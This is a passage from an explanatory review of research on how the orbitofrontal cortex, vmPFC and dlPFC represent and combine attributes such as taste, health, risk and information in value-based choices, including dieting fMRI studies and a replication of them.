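Raghuraman and Padoa-Schioppa (2014), in *Integration of Multiple Determinants in the Neuronal Computation of Economic Values*, tested whether offer value cells encode more than juice volume by making some of the juice uncertain. A cell that encodes only volume should respond equally to four certain drops and to a 50 per cent chance of four drops. Offer value cells and chosen value cells instead combined volume with probability, and both groups reflected the monkeys' attitude to risk. Other cells encoded the risk itself, so one of the components of value was also encoded separately.

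Several experiments reviewed by Padoa-Schioppa and Cai used other attributes. Roesch and Olson found that OFC neurons responded in opposite directions to the amount of juice and the delay before it came, as expected if value rises with amount and falls with delay. In an experiment by Watson and Platt, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC activity followed the value implied by that trade.

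*Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports on 786 OFC neurons recorded while monkeys chose between juices that also differed in action cost. Some cells encoded the value of a particular juice, as in the earlier experiments. Others encoded the value of the high-cost or low-cost option, whichever juice it was. OFC apparently doesn't have one fixed list of goods with a value cell for each.

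Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) offered monkeys bundles that each contained two different juices. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between a bundle with 4 drops of blackcurrant and 1 of grape and a bundle with 2 of blackcurrant and 3 of grape. Those bundles lie on the same *indifference curve*, a line through all the bundles that the animal wants equally. A neuron that encodes the amount of just one juice should fire differently for the two bundles, but a neuron that encodes their combined value should fire at the same rate for both. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a summary of the research, describes single neurons that fired at the same rate for equally preferred bundles. They also fired more for a preferred bundle even when it contained less of one of the juices.

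This is stricter evidence than a correlation with value, because the test holds value constant while both attributes change. It doesn't show that the neurons add the values of the two juices, since a cell could follow the curves whatever rule the monkey used to combine them. In later experiments with bundles, the monkeys drank until they began to tire of one juice. The indifference curves changed shape, and cells that encoded chosen value followed the new curves. The amounts hadn't changed, so the cells can't have been following amounts alone.

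For fat and sugar, the best behavioural and single-neuron evidence comes from different laboratories. Huang, Sutcliffe and Grabenhorst (2021) found that monkeys preferred liquids with more fat and sugar and traded these nutrients against the volume on offer. The liquids' thickness and slipperiness explained much of the preference. Rolls's laboratory recorded from OFC neurons while monkeys had food in their mouths. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* shows two of these neurons, both of which responded to thickness. One didn't distinguish between tastes, while the other also responded to some tastes and to capsaicin, which makes chillies hot. Neurons that fired for cream also fired for paraffin oil and silicone oil, which provide no nourishment, so they were responding to the feel of fat rather than the nutrient.

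Most of these taste and texture cells also stopped responding to a food once the monkey had eaten its fill of it, but still responded to other foods. Cells in the primary taste cortex, one stage earlier, kept firing. In the weighted-sum model, the signal from such an OFC cell is closer to one attribute multiplied by its current weight than to the attribute alone or the total. However, the weight seems to belong to a particular food, and the monkey can be tired of cream without being tired of everything fatty.

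### Separate codes for water and information

In all the choice experiments so far, cells combined attributes roughly as the monkeys did. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin report the clearest exception in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (2015). Their monkeys chose between gambles for water, some of which came with advance notice of the result. The notice couldn't change the gamble's outcome, but the monkeys reliably gave up water to get it, so their choices combined two attributes, water and information.

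Suppose advance information is worth 0.3 units of water to a monkey. Each neuron has one coefficient for water and one for information. If the neurons encode combined value, the information coefficient should be 0.3 times the water coefficient in every neuron. Some neurons may respond more strongly than others, and some may fire less as value rises, but they should all fall along a straight line when one coefficient is plotted against the other.

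Blanchard and colleagues found that OFC neurons encoded the water and the information, but the two codes were orthogonal, so a cell's response to one didn't help to predict its response to the other. The result therefore doesn't depend on how many cells passed a significance test for both attributes. In mice given a similar choice, different but overlapping groups of OFC neurons responded to odours that predicted information and odours that predicted water.

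The brain can compute total value even when different neurons encode different attributes. If one neuron's firing rate is 10 times the amount of water and another's is 10 times the amount of information, a third neuron can multiply the first rate by 0.1 and the second by 0.03 and add them to get water + 0.3 × information, the monkey's value for the gamble. A decoder can compute the same sum, so decoding value from OFC patterns, as several of the human experiments did, doesn't show that any single OFC neuron encodes value.

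### Comparing like with like

A more recent experiment suggests that OFC neurons may not need the total. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) trained two monkeys to choose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery. Each drink appeared as a pair of bars. The height of each bar showed the level of one attribute, and its colour showed whether taller meant better or worse. The researchers tracked the monkeys' eyes.

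Expected utility theory would have the monkeys multiply a drink's worth by its probability. Their choices fitted a weighted sum better. But a weighted sum allows two ways of choosing. Suppose that sweetness and probability both have a weight of 1, that drink A has levels 4 and 2, and that drink B has levels 2 and 5. The monkey could add up each drink, get 6 and 7, and take B. Or it could compare sweetness with sweetness (A is 2 better) and probability with probability (A is 3 worse), and take B because A is 1 worse overall. In symbols,

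*V*A − *V*B = *w*₁(*a*₁A − *a*₁B) + *w*₂(*a*₂A − *a*₂B),

so the two methods always lead to the same choice, and the weights estimated from choices can't show which one an animal uses.

Perkins and Rich used the bar colours to test whether monkeys compare like attributes across drinks or first combine the attributes of each drink. On some trials, the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules, as did the two probability bars, which makes like attributes harder to compare. On others, the two bars of the same drink followed opposite rules, which makes each drink's attributes harder to combine. The monkeys made more mistakes on the first kind of trial than when all the bars followed the same rule, even when one drink was better in both respects. Mismatches within a drink did not detectably increase mistakes. The monkeys' first shift of gaze was also most often between like attributes, consistent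 with direct comparison.

The researchers recorded 322 OFC neurons. At any moment, only about 10 per cent encoded both attributes of the drink the monkey chose in the same direction, as a combined value signal would. Almost none did so for the rejected drink. Between 20 and 30 per cent encoded a single attribute. The researchers used a looser threshold for each attribute when testing for joint encoding than when testing for single encoding, so that the two patterns were about equally likely to arise by chance. A cell that responded strongly to sweetness and faintly to probability could still have counted as a single-attribute cell, but the single-attribute cells showed no tendency to respond to the other attribute. The percentages depend on the criteria used, so 10 per cent is not a general estimate of the share of value cells in the OFC.

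About a fifth of a second after the monkey looked at a bar showing one attribute of a drink, neurons tended to fire more the better that attribute was, and less the better the same attribute of the other drink was. If the monkey then looked at the other drink's matching bar, these effects reversed. Neurons whose firing rose more with the attribute being viewed also tended to show a larger drop with the matching attribute. The correlation between the two effects was −0.47 when the monkey was looking at sweetness and −0.86 when it was looking at probability. The effects of the two attributes of the same drink were unrelated. Perkins and Rich conclude that OFC neurons compare attributes, and that the few signals combining a drink's attributes, which came later in the trial, reflect the drink the monkey expects rather than the basis for choosing it.

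The effect was clear across the population but modest in individual cells, with at most 10 per cent encoding any one attribute relative to the gaze at any time. The display may also have encouraged the strategy, because two bars of the same kind are easy to compare by height. In the juice experiments, comparing an amount of apple juice with an amount of grape juice was no use to the monkey until it had taken into account which juice it preferred. Perkins and Rich also discuss an experiment that revealed attributes one at a time. Cells responded in the same direction to the first two attributes when these belonged to the same option, as if combining them, but in opposite directions when the two were of the same kind and belonged to different options. OFC cells may therefore add or compare attributes depending on what the animal has seen so far.

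That could also explain why only some experiments find signals of the difference in value between options. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other, which controls where the animal's attention is. Many neurons encoded the difference in value when the second option appeared. A menu-invariant cell shouldn't respond to the alternative at all, so menu invariance is hard to reconcile with the comparisons in Perkins and Rich's experiment unless the two kinds of task engage OFC neurons differently.

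### The case against value

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) proposed that the OFC's primary function is to compute the identity and subjective value of goods. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not represent economic value there or anywhere else. In economics, value is a summary of choices. An animal that chooses consistently can be described as maximising value, but this doesn't mean that it uses an internal measure of value to choose. Sripada later drew the same distinction in defending a common currency. People and animals often use shortcuts, such as taking the option that is better on the most important attribute. They can also learn what to do in a situation by strengthening whichever response worked, without storing the value of each option. And since value in any experiment is correlated with other variables,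 such as attention or the response the animal is about to make, a correlation between firing and value is weak evidence that a neuron's function is to encode value.

Wilson, Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv (2014) proposed an alternative account, in which the OFC represents the current *state* of a task, meaning everything about the situation that bears on what will happen next, especially what the animal can't see. For example, after a monkey has chosen, the screen may look the same whether apple or grape juice is coming, but the states are different. This account therefore predicts chosen juice cells. It also allows for value signals, because the state can include how good the expected outcome is, but it gives no reason to expect that neurons merge water and information into one number. The orthogonal codes in Blanchard and colleagues' experiment fit this account well.

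The accounts differ most over variables that matter to the task but have no value of their own. Tsujimoto and colleagues had monkeys look left or right following a rule based on their previous move, and OFC neurons encoded which target the monkey had just selected. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that the targets differed only in location, so the cells may have encoded the identity of the chosen target, just as chosen juice cells encode the identity of a juice. The reply is consistent, but it makes their theory much harder to distinguish from its rival. If the OFC encodes the identity of anything relevant to behaviour, as well as its value, it represents a good part of the task's state.

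The evidence from satiety and bundles is harder to explain for critics who doubt that these neurons encode value. If a cell fires equally for two physically different bundles and changes its response when the monkey's preferences change, its firing at least tracks something very close to subjective value. Direct learning of responses could produce a similar signal if the cell's firing reflected how strongly the monkey was inclined to take each bundle. To separate value from inclination, researchers would need to change an outcome's value without letting the animal practise the choice again.

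In *devaluation* experiments, animals eat their fill of one food before choosing. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* (Murray and Fellows, 2021) describes a version in which monkeys choose between objects that they have learned hide different foods. Healthy monkeys immediately avoid the objects that hide the devalued food, so they can't be relying on old habits. OFC damage makes monkeys less likely to avoid these objects, although they still have normal food preferences and can still become full. But they would fail in the same way whether they had lost track of the food's value or of which food each object hid. Monkeys with amygdala damage also fail this test.

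Stimulation is more specific. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that a weak electric current in the OFC disrupted monkeys' comparison of juices without altering the value of the offers. In the choice curve, a current that made juice A seem worse would lower the exchange rate, whereas one that interfered only with the comparison would leave the rate at 4.1 but make the monkey choose less consistently. This is good evidence that the OFC takes part in choosing, but the juices differed mainly in type and amount, and the result would look much the same if the region were comparing attributes.

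Results from other animals conflict. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or silencing the OFC has sometimes impaired choice and sometimes not. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, conclude that rats use value signals in the OFC to learn from outcomes, not to choose. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that in rodents different OFC cells encode the amount of food and the delay before it, and that rodent OFC may not correspond closely to primate OFC. Rodent results are therefore a poor basis for either supporting or rejecting the idea that monkey OFC neurons encode value.

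Comparisons between monkeys and people need the same caution. Most of these recordings come from the central OFC, in areas 11 and 13, whereas value signals in human scans usually appear nearer the midline. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call this difference puzzling because the two zones have different connections, and suggest that distorted scanner signals in the central OFC may explain part of it. In monkeys, damage to area 14, in the medial OFC, didn't impair choices after devaluation. So the single-attribute cells in Perkins and Rich's experiment don't refute the claim that human vmPFC combines attributes. Perkins and Rich note that recordings in monkeys have given stronger evidence of neurons comparing whole options in the vmPFC than in the OFC.

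## How self-control changes the weights

Suppose a woman on a diet loves chocolate but turns down a chocolate bar. With the ratings and weights from the earlier example (0.6 for taste and 0.2 for health), the bar is worth 0.8 to her, so she should prefer it to a neutral food worth 0. Her weights may change when she exercises self-control. If they become 0.4 for taste and 0.6 for health, the bar is worth −0.4, and she turns it down because on balance she doesn't want it. Alternatively, the bar may still be worth 0.8 to her, but a separate control process stops her from acting on that value.

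A person's choices alone can't show whether self-control changes the weights she gives to taste and health or a controller overrides her values. If a controller vetoed most unhealthy foods, a regression of her choices on taste and health would also return a larger health weight, even though health contributed no more to value than before. Researchers have therefore looked at the value signal in the vmPFC. The signal for chocolate she refuses should be weak if her weights have changed, but as strong as ever if a controller overrides her values.

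The dlPFC is the usual candidate for a controller. Glascher (2012) describes partly distinct prefrontal networks for cognitive control and valuation, with valuation mainly in the lower and middle parts of the prefrontal cortex. The two networks interact, so the dlPFC could either change the values or compete with them.

### Dieters in the scanner

Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, studied 37 people who said they were dieting. In the scanner, each participant rated 50 foods for taste and for health. The researchers then picked a reference food that the participant had rated neutral on both. The participant chose between it and each of the other foods on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes", and one decision, drawn at random, counted for real. These answers measured subjective value, which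 the paper calls goal value.

The researchers sorted the participants by their choices. To count as self-controllers, participants had to refuse tasty unhealthy foods, or accept healthy ones they disliked, on more than half of the trials where taste and health conflicted. Health also had to predict their decisions better than taste did, by two statistical measures. Nineteen people met these criteria and formed one group, and 18 who met none formed the other.

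Activity in the vmPFC rose with goal value in all participants. To separate the attributes, the researchers found the part of each person's vmPFC that followed their goal values most closely, and regressed its activity on their taste and health ratings. Activity rose with both health (*t* = 4.20) and taste (*t* = 3.31) in the self-controllers, but only with taste (*t* = 7.28) in the other dieters. People whose decisions depended more on health also had a vmPFC signal that depended more on health.

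A region on the left side of the frontal lobe, which the researchers called dlPFC, was more active in the self-controllers than in the other dieters when they resisted temptation. In both groups, it was more active when self-control succeeded than when it failed. The researchers found no direct coupling between this region and the vmPFC, but they found an indirect route through area 46, a nearby region involved in working memory. When self-controllers were deciding about unhealthy foods, higher activity in the dlPFC went with lower activity in area 46. Activity in area 46 rose and fell with activity in the vmPFC. If the influence runs from the dlPFC to the vmPFC, a more active dlPFC would lower the value signal for tempting foods.

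Hare and colleagues concluded that the vmPFC's value signal reflects health only when the dlPFC contributes. They speculated that the vmPFC first evolved to predict short-term value, and that humans later became able to add long-term considerations through regions such as the dlPFC. In an earlier dispute, McClure and colleagues had proposed that a patient valuation system, which includes the dlPFC, competes with an impatient one, while Kable and Glimcher had argued for a single system. Because dlPFC activity did not follow the health ratings, Hare and colleagues inferred that the region adjusts the vmPFC's value signal rather than carrying a competing one.

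The vmPFC result gives only limited support for this mechanism. The researchers defined self-controllers as people whose choices depended on health, so any region that tracks how much people want a food should respond more to health in that group. The result is consistent with changed weights but doesn't show what changed them. The evidence for the dlPFC's role comes from its activity and the coupling. The researchers also didn't test whether the two groups differed in how strongly the vmPFC responded to health.

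### A replication with 80 people

By 2022, other papers had cited the experiment more than 2,000 times, but nobody had directly repeated it. Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, did so in a preregistered study of 80 people in the Netherlands. They replaced the foods because Dutch shops don't sell many of the original American snacks, but the new set had similar average ratings for taste and health.

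Only six of the 80 participants met the original criteria for a self-controller. As planned, the researchers relaxed the criteria and counted anyone who showed self-control on at least half of the conflict trials. This gave them 15 self-controllers and 65 others. Even so, the self-controllers accepted only 19 per cent of the tasty unhealthy foods, compared with 73 per cent for the others. The sample was twice the size of the original but contained fewer self-controllers, which limited its power to detect differences between the groups.

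The value signal replicated well. Activity in the vmPFC, close to the original location, rose with goal value in both groups, and the result remained significant after correction for testing the whole brain. Activity in the striatum also rose with goal value, though less reliably.

The results for health were less clear. Activity in the vmPFC rose with health in the self-controllers (*p* = 0.046) but not significantly in the other participants. Scholz and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups (estimate 0.276, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.048 to 0.599, *p* = 0.093). The data are compatible with no difference or with one about twice as large as the estimate. Taste had a clear effect on vmPFC activity in the other participants but no significant effect in the self-controllers, whereas the original study had found an effect of taste in both groups.

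The dlPFC result did not replicate. The original analysis had found more activity in self-controllers than in the others during successful self-control. In the new data, the only differences that passed the original threshold were lower activity in self-controllers in several areas, including the left dlPFC and the vmPFC, and none survived a stricter correction. Scholz and colleagues suggest that self-controllers may find tempting foods less valuable in the first place, and so have less to suppress.

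The original finding may also have been outside the dlPFC. Its peak was at (−48, 15, 24), which Scholz and colleagues place in the inferior frontal gyrus, a neighbouring fold that anatomists generally don't count as dorsolateral. For their own coupling analysis, Scholz and colleagues used a region that combined the anatomical left dlPFC with a map of locations reported in earlier research on self-control.

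Among the 15 self-controllers, they found neither the original indirect route nor the negative relation between dlPFC and vmPFC activity (*p* = 0.91). When they included all 59 participants who had shown any self-control, the dlPFC was negatively coupled to a small part of the vmPFC and to a small area near the original intermediate region. That area was positively coupled to another part of the vmPFC, as in the original. But the dlPFC was also positively coupled to a further medial frontal area, which overlapped slightly with the area that followed goal value. The negatively coupled part of the vmPFC didn't overlap with the goal-value area at all, though it should have if the dlPFC was turning down the value signal.

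### How picking the best voxel creates an effect

One part of the original dlPFC finding seemed to replicate at first. Following the original procedure, Scholz and colleagues searched each participant's dlPFC for the voxel with the largest increase in activity from failed to successful self-control. At those voxels, activity was significantly higher for successes than for failures in both groups.

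They then repeated the procedure in white matter, which consists mainly of nerve fibres connecting different regions. There is no known reason for white matter to be more active when someone turns down tempting food. Yet the result looked much the same, and both groups appeared to show more activity in successful trials. When they instead averaged all the voxels in their dlPFC region, the difference between successes and failures disappeared.

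The effect in white matter comes from selecting, in each participant, the voxel with the largest difference between self-control successes and failures. Suppose a region has 100 voxels, none of which responds to self-control. Noise will still make the measured difference vary from voxel to voxel, say with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the voxels are independent, the largest of the 100 differences will be about 2.5 on average. Nearly every participant will therefore have a voxel with a large positive difference, and a statistical test across participants will be highly significant. In real scans, neighbouring voxels have similar noise, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

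The same kind of selection could also have inflated the health result in the vmPFC, because the researchers chose each person's voxel for how well its activity matched her decisions. If all the voxels contained only noise, they would have chosen the one whose noise most resembled her decisions. If her decisions followed 0.6 × taste + 0.2 × health, that voxel's coefficients for taste and health would tend towards a ratio of three to one. For a self-controller with weights of 0.2 and 0.6, the ratio would tend towards one to three. Selection alone could make the vmPFC appear to respond more to health in people whose choices depend more on health.

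The relation between behaviour and the vmPFC signal did replicate (*p* = 0.005). It is the most direct evidence that the signal varies with people's weights, and it is better suited than the group comparison to a sample with few self-controllers. But both the original study and the replication measured the signal in voxels chosen separately for each person, so this selection may have contributed to both results. When Scholz and colleagues averaged across the vmPFC region, the pattern for taste and health was similar but much weaker, and the effect of health in self-controllers was no longer significant. The evidence for the basic value signal is more secure because it came from a whole-brain analysis that did not choose a different voxel for each person.

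Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the region with separate data. *Mapping expectancy-based appetitive placebo effects onto the brain in women* (2024) located the dlPFC with a task that required participants to ignore distracting information, then examined the same spot while participants chose foods. The study still found coupling between the dlPFC and the vmPFC, and found it again with an anatomically defined dlPFC. So the two regions probably interact during food choice.

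### Self-control on instruction

Comparisons between dieters can't separate self-control from other differences between people. Someone who refuses cake may have trained herself to resist it, or may never have liked cake much. Experiments on *cognitive regulation* avoid this problem by instructing the same person to choose in different ways.

The instructions change choices a great deal. Tusche and Hutcherson found large shifts in the weights in their experiment on generosity. They also had 36 people choose foods naturally, while focusing on health, or while focusing on taste. People made healthy choices 44 per cent of the time when they chose naturally and 79 per cent of the time when they focused on health. In *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects*, Wilson, HajiHosseini and Hutcherson (2021) ran a similar experiment with 50 people,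 but replaced the focus on taste with an instruction to avoid any craving for the food.

| Study | Instruction | Taste weight | Health weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tusche and Hutcherson | Choose naturally | 0.0163 | −0.0003 |
| Tusche and Hutcherson | Focus on health | 0.0044 | 0.0121 |
| Tusche and Hutcherson | Focus on taste | 0.0167 | −0.0019 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Choose naturally | 0.30 | 0.05 |
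| Wilson and colleagues | Focus on health | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Avoid craving | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The numbers in the two studies are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a study. In both, focusing on health raised the health weight and lowered the taste weight. Focusing on taste made little difference, presumably because people already chose mainly by taste. Trying to avoid craving lowered the taste weight but did not change the health weight. Focusing on health and resisting craving therefore change the weights differently, though both can lead someone to refuse chocolate.

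Tusche and Hutcherson found no detectable effect of instructions on attribute information in the vmPFC, but they did find one in the right dlPFC. Patterns there carried more information about healthiness when people focused on health, and more about tastiness when they chose naturally or focused on taste. A decoder trained on one attribute could not predict the other, so the dlPFC seemed to represent them separately. People whose dlPFC patterns changed in a characteristic way when they regulated their food choices changed their taste and health weights more. The same patterns also predicted how much they had reduced the weight on their own payment in the generosity task, an average of 16 months earlier.

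Wilson and colleagues measured average activity instead of patterns and reached a similar result. Activity in the dlPFC followed healthiness more closely when people focused on health. In the region they called vmPFC, activity followed tastiness to about the same degree under all three instructions, although taste had much less influence on choices under two of them. After taste and health ratings were accounted for, activity in this medial region predicted decisions on individual trials better when people chose naturally than when they tried to avoid craving (*p* = 0.03). There was a similar but weaker trend when natural choice was compared with focusing on health (*p* = 0.08).

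The value signal stays the same but has less influence on choice, which looks like evidence for a controller. But the coordinates make it doubtful that the signal came from the vmPFC. The region was centred at (−6, 24, 18), about 3 centimetres from the peak in Bartra and colleagues' meta-analysis, mostly because it was higher up. The paper's results table lists that location as medial prefrontal cortex, in area 24. The unchanged signal may have been in the anterior cingulate cortex, and the value signal in the vmPFC below it could still have changed.

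An earlier experiment had suggested the same division of labour. *Cognitive Regulation during Decision Making Shifts Behavioral Control* (Hutcherson, Plassmann and colleagues, 2012) distinguished between *value modulation*, in which regulation changes a region's value signal, and *behavioural control modulation*, in which it changes how much that signal affects the decision. According to Wilson and colleagues, the vmPFC's value signals did not change when participants tried to reduce their craving. Overall activity in the dlPFC fell but became more strongly related to people's stated preferences. The 2012 paper's title describes this as a shift in control between two value systems, which is close to the view that Hare and colleagues had rejected.

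Hare and colleagues had rejected the idea that the dlPFC values health, partly because they found no health signal there. Two later experiments did find one when people were told to think about health. The instruction may explain the signal, since following it requires keeping healthiness in mind and the dlPFC is involved in working memory. If so, the dlPFC could be supplying information about health for another region to weigh, and the signal need not mean that the dlPFC values health itself.

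Regulation can have a lasting effect on how much people want foods. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment rated how much they wanted each food before the scan and again about an hour after regulating. Among foods that had appeared with the health instruction, wanting shifted more towards the healthier ones than it did among the other foods. A controller that only blocked actions in the moment would not have this effect. The reduced influence of taste did not last. People whose dlPFC responded more to health during regulation tended to have smaller lasting changes, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.25) and significant only in a one-sided test.

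### Craving and emotion

Much of the evidence linking the dlPFC to self-control comes from studies in which people try to reinterpret tempting food, for example by thinking about its bad effects. Giuliani, Mann and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Systems Underlying the Reappraisal of Personally Craved Foods*, found more activity in the dlPFC and other control regions when people did this than when they only looked at the food. The effect appeared for both craved and non-craved foods. *Brain Activity Associated With Regulating Food Cravings* reports that studies regularly find such increases.

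That seems to conflict with the two choice experiments, in which dlPFC activity fell when people tried to avoid craving. The difference may come from the comparison conditions. Reinterpreting a picture of cake takes effort and looking at it takes almost none, so any effortful mental task might raise dlPFC activity relative to looking. In the choice experiments, people had to make a decision under every instruction.

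In *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success*, Maier and Hare (2020) tested whether people use the same processes to manage emotion and appetite. Participants viewed pleasant and unpleasant photographs, and on some trials tried to weaken their feelings through reappraisal, which meant imagining a different story behind the scene, such as that it came from a film. Reappraisal raised the average feeling about unpleasant photographs from 2.7 to 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 9, and lowered it for pleasant ones from 7.1 to 5.2. In a separate task, participants decided whether to eat foods that they had rated for taste and health.

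Maier and Hare found that people with a larger increase in medial and lateral prefrontal and striatal activity during successful reappraisal were also better at dietary self-control. Activity during food choice, however, was not related to how well people reappraised emotions. Maier and Hare treated these as separate questions, but the absence of the second relation makes a single shared controller less likely. Only 31 people had usable scans from both tasks. The correlation also fits the idea of changed weights, since people who are good at reinterpreting a photograph may also be good at changing how they see a food.

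### Evidence accumulation

If the dlPFC isn't a controller, something else must explain why it is often more active when people resist temptation. In *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*, Hutcherson and Tusche (2022) propose that this activity reflects the accumulation of evidence for and against an option. In a drift-diffusion model, this noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. When the option's value is close to that of the alternative, the evidence builds slowly and the decision takes longer.

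In this example, a person chooses between a neutral food worth 0 and one of two unhealthy foods. The table shows each food's value with her natural weights (0.6 for taste and 0.2 for health) and with those weights reversed because she is focusing on health.

| Food | Choosing naturally | Focusing on health |
|---|---|---|
| Very tasty, slightly unhealthy (+2, −1) | 1.0, quick yes | −0.2, slow, usually no |
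| Slightly tasty, very unhealthy (+1, −2) | 0.2, slow, usually yes | −1.0, quick no |

When she chooses naturally, she almost always accepts the very tasty food, so most of her refusals involve the other one. Those decisions are slow, and a region that accumulates evidence will be more active during them. A researcher will therefore find more activity when self-control succeeds than when it fails, even though no part of her brain is suppressing anything. When she focuses on health, the slow decisions are instead those about the very tasty kind, which now makes up most of the unhealthy food she accepts, so the region will be more active when self-control fails.

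A controller that suppresses temptation should be more active during successes in both cases, so the two accounts make opposite predictions for people who focus on health. Hutcherson and Tusche tested their account in generosity and food experiments. Accumulation models predicted how dlPFC activity varied from trial to trial, and the usual difference in activity between virtuous and selfish or indulgent choices shrank or reversed when people deliberately pursued the virtuous goal.

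The account could also explain why the original study and the replication disagreed about the dlPFC. If self-controllers give health a large weight, refusing cake is an easy decision for them and should involve less dlPFC activity than in other people. Scholz and colleagues found weak differences in this direction. The balance between taste and health depends on the foods and the people, so another sample could produce the opposite result.

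Other findings suggest that the dlPFC has a role beyond resisting temptation. Rudorf and Hare found that its interaction with the vmPFC matters for flexible decisions in general, according to Technology Networks' *How various brain areas interact in decisions*. In *From attributes to value* (2025), coloured frames marking a food's healthiness raised activity in the dlPFC. For yellow and red frames, the increase appeared when people bid for the food and when they rated its healthiness or taste. The researchers interpret this as cognitive control, but people have no temptation to resist when they are only rating how healthy a pizza is. Green frames also raised activity in control regions, although they don't warn against the food.

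Accumulation can't explain all of the results. An accumulator adds up the evidence from all attributes, so it should represent a point of value the same way whether it comes from taste or health. But Tusche and Hutcherson found separate patterns for the two in the dlPFC. The dlPFC is a large area, and some of its neurons may represent attributes while others accumulate the evidence they provide. Wilson and colleagues' results are also hard to explain by accumulation, since dlPFC activity was lowest when people tried to avoid craving, even though they took longest to decide under that instruction (1,440 milliseconds on average, against 1,322 when choosing naturally). But the analysis controlled for decision time, which would remove much of the effect that accumulation predicts.

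### Disturbing the dlPFC

Brain stimulation can test whether the dlPFC affects choices. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses that alter activity in the cortex beneath it. Some patterns of repeated pulses disrupt the area for several minutes after they end.

When Camus and colleagues (2009) disrupted the right dlPFC with repeated magnetic pulses, participants placed lower values on foods. This suggests that the region contributes to an option's value or to the process of acting on it, which is consistent with the auction experiments in which dlPFC activity rose with people's bids. If the region held appetite back, disrupting it should have made the foods more attractive.

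The best causal evidence for a separate controller comes from choices about money. Figner and colleagues (2010), in *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, disrupted the left lateral prefrontal cortex and found that people more often chose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Their ratings of how attractive the immediate and delayed rewards were did not change. Disrupting the right side had no such effect. These results fit the idea that the left region helps people act on their values when an immediate reward tempts them. But the ratings may have been less sensitive than the choices and so failed to detect a small change in value.

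Baumgartner and colleagues (2011) found evidence that the dlPFC influences the vmPFC, as Hare and colleagues had proposed, at least for fairness. Disrupting the right dlPFC made people more willing to accept unfair offers of money that they would otherwise have rejected at a cost to themselves. Scans showed less activity in both regions, and weaker coupling between them, than in people whose dlPFC had not been disrupted. An intact dlPFC was therefore associated with more vmPFC activity, whereas in the dieting experiment more dlPFC activity was associated with less vmPFC activity.

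These results come from different sides of the brain and different kinds of choice, so they don't show that the dlPFC has a single function. Clinical writing can make its role seem more settled. *Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, a review of the method as a treatment for obesity in people with schizophrenia, presents inhibiting food cravings as an established function of the dlPFC.

None of the three experiments estimated separate weights for taste and health, which would be a much better test of what the dlPFC does. If the dlPFC raises the weight on health, disrupting it should lower the health coefficient and leave the taste coefficient unchanged or raise it. If it accumulates evidence for all attributes alike, disrupting it should make choices less consistent, which would shrink both coefficients by the same proportion. If it vetoes unhealthy foods, disrupting it should lead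 people to accept more of them without changing their ratings of how much they want each food.

### Changed weights or a separate controller

The evidence favors the view that self-control changes the weights over the view that a controller blocks the action and leaves value intact. In both the original dieting experiment and its replication, vmPFC activity tracked people's decisions, including when they turned down foods they found tasty. Scholz and colleagues also found less vmPFC activity when self-control succeeded than when it failed. If the tempting option had kept its full value and a controller had only blocked the action, vmPFC activity should have stayed high.

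fMRI is too slow to show whether the vmPFC signal fell before or after the decision. The signal may also reflect how well a food fits the person's current goal, as Frömer and colleagues found for consumer products. Chocolate fits a dieter's goal poorly, so activity could be low even if she still craves it.

The instruction experiments fit less well with a single value signal that changes with the weights. They suggest that regulation changes attribute signals in the dlPFC, or the influence that different regions have on the decision, more than it changes the vmPFC. A shift in influence could still change the choice weights. For example, if one region's signal follows taste and another's follows health, giving the first less influence and the second more would shift the weights toward health without changing either signal. The brain would then be applying the weights as it combines the signals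 into a decision, and a researcher who measured only the activity within each region would miss the change.

The 2009 proposal that the dlPFC changes the weights by adjusting the vmPFC has much less support than the change in weights itself. Its main activity finding did not replicate, its coupling result replicated only in part, and accumulation could also explain why the dlPFC is active. *The unique neural circuits underlying top-down and bottom-up motivated self-control* (Bachman, Janet and colleagues, 2026) still starts from a weighted sum in the vmPFC, but treats deliberate regulation as only one way to encourage healthier choices. People can also come to weigh health more heavily without trying to control themselves.

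## How attention and timing change the weights

Researchers can change how much health counts in people's food choices without asking them to resist temptation. Hare, Malmaud and Rangel (2011) scanned 33 non-dieters, who had fasted for three hours, while they decided whether to eat each of 180 foods. Participants had up to three seconds to answer "strong no", "no", "yes" or "strong yes" to each food. One answer was drawn at random, and anyone who had said yes to that food had to eat it.

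Before every ten foods, participants saw an on-screen cue to consider the foods' healthiness, their taste, or whatever came naturally to mind. The researchers stressed that participants should still choose what they preferred. After the scan, participants rated all the foods for taste and health, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate how much each attribute counted under each cue.

People said yes to 34 per cent of the foods after the health cue and 50 per cent when they chose naturally. The average drop was about equal to its standard deviation across people, which is a large effect. The table compares the health cue with natural choice.

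| Measure | Change after the health cue | *t* |
|---|---|---|
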